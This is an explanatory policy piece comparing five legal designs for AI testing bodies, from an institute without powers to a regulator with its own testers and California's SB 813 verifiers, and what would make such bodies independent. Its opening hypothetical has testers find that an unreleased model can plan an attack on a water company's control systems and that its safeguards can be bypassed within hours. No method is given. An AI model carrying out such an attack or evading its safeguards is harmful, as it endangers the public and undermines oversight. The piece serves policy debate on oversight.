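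### One finding, five outcomes

Suppose that on a Monday, testers find that an unreleased model can plan and carry out a complete attack on a water company's control systems. They can also get past the model's safeguards within a few hours. The developer, which plans to release the model on Friday, replies that the simulated network was unrealistically weak and that a rival's model can already do the same.

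According to SCL's summary of the British committee's report, companies, the public and Parliament should know who sets the limits and on what evidence, how to challenge a decision, and who acts when a company breaks the limits. The five designs differ on these points.

| Design | Who decides whether to release | On what authority | How fast | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute without powers | Developer | It controls the model | By Friday | Nobody |
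| Institute with a right of access | Developer | It controls the model; the law covers only access | By Friday | The developer can challenge a demand for access, but nobody can challenge the release |
| Regulator with its own testers | Regulator | A law that allows it to delay releases | Possibly the same day | Developer, to a tribunal or court |
| Separate regulator | Regulator, using the institute's evidence | A law that allows it to delay releases | Days or weeks, unless it can issue a temporary order | Developer, to a tribunal or court |
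| Private verifier under SB 813 | Developer | The law does not require it to hire or obey a verifier | By Friday | Nobody before release, though people harmed later can sue |

An institute without powers could still warn the developer, brief ministers and, if its agreements allowed, publish the disagreement. Any of these might persuade the developer to wait. But the developer could also withdraw access to its next model, so the institute would have to decide whether publishing was worth the risk of losing later tests.

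A legal right of access would be valuable even without a power to punish, because it would remove that threat. It would not stop the release, but the institute could publish a critical finding without risking its access to the next model.

A regulator with its own testers could move fastest, because the people who found the problem would work beside the people who sign the order. Under British workplace safety law, an inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can ban an activity immediately. The employer then has 21 days to appeal to a tribunal, and the ban normally stays in force during the appeal. A similar power over AI models would prevent a rushed release, but a developer could lose weeks of sales and part of its lead over competitors because of a mistaken order. Judges would therefore need access to technical advice, and would have to decide appeals much faster than most court cases.

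A separate regulator would give a second opinion before anyone stopped the release. Its staff might find that the developer was right about the weak network. To save time, the law could let the regulator impose a short delay, perhaps ten days, as soon as the institute formally reported a severe danger. The regulator would then hear both sides and decide whether to extend the delay. It would need a few technical specialists of its own for this, but far fewer than the institute needs.

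California's arrangement is poorly suited to this kind of emergency. A developer might not have hired a verifier. If it had, the verifier would describe its methods and funding in an annual report, but SB 813 does not require it to tell the state about a dangerous finding before a release. The audit might matter only in a lawsuit after someone had used the model in an attack.

A British regulator could keep the model out of the British market, but not out of other markets, and could warn water companies. A technical institute could give the same warning without new powers.

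### What would make a testing body independent?

A testing body can depend on the companies that give it access or on the politicians who fund it. A legal right of access addresses only its dependence on companies. A law that establishes the body, secure funding, protection against dismissal and a right to publish would help reduce its dependence on politicians.

No law establishes AISI, which is why Andy Burnham could move it to another department on his first day as prime minister. The Tony Blair Institute's paper warns against repeating the example of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which it argues was less effective because the British government never carried out its plan to make the centre an independent body. The paper's preferred model is the National Data Guardian, an adviser on the use of health data who is independent by law but leaves enforcement to another body.

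A government can weaken an institute without abolishing it by cutting its funding. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, AISI received £240 million from the government in 2025, which would last three to four years at its present annual budget. That is more secure than an annual grant, but a later government could change it. A levy on developers could supply steadier money, as fees from drug companies do for the MHRA, provided the law sets the rate and no developer can reduce its payment by refusing a test.

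Rules on dismissal would protect an institute head who delivers bad news. The American testing centre, CAISI, lost its new head within days in April 2026. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the government's economic forecasts, is a stronger model. The chancellor needs the agreement of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its leaders. The office has a legal right to the government information it needs and must publish its forecasts, but it cannot tell the chancellor what to do. A testing institute could have the same protections without becoming a regulator.

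Legal protection depends on a government's willingness to respect it. American law lets a president remove a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving any of these reasons.

A right to publish would probably be the easiest of the four guarantees to introduce. An institute would still have to withhold details that could help an attacker, and give developers time to fix flaws. SB 813 offers a way to limit this secrecy. A verifier that removes sensitive material from its annual report must generally explain what kind of information is missing and why, and keep the full version for five years. AISI has no guaranteed right to publish, and a prime minister less concerned than Burnham could have kept its November letter private.
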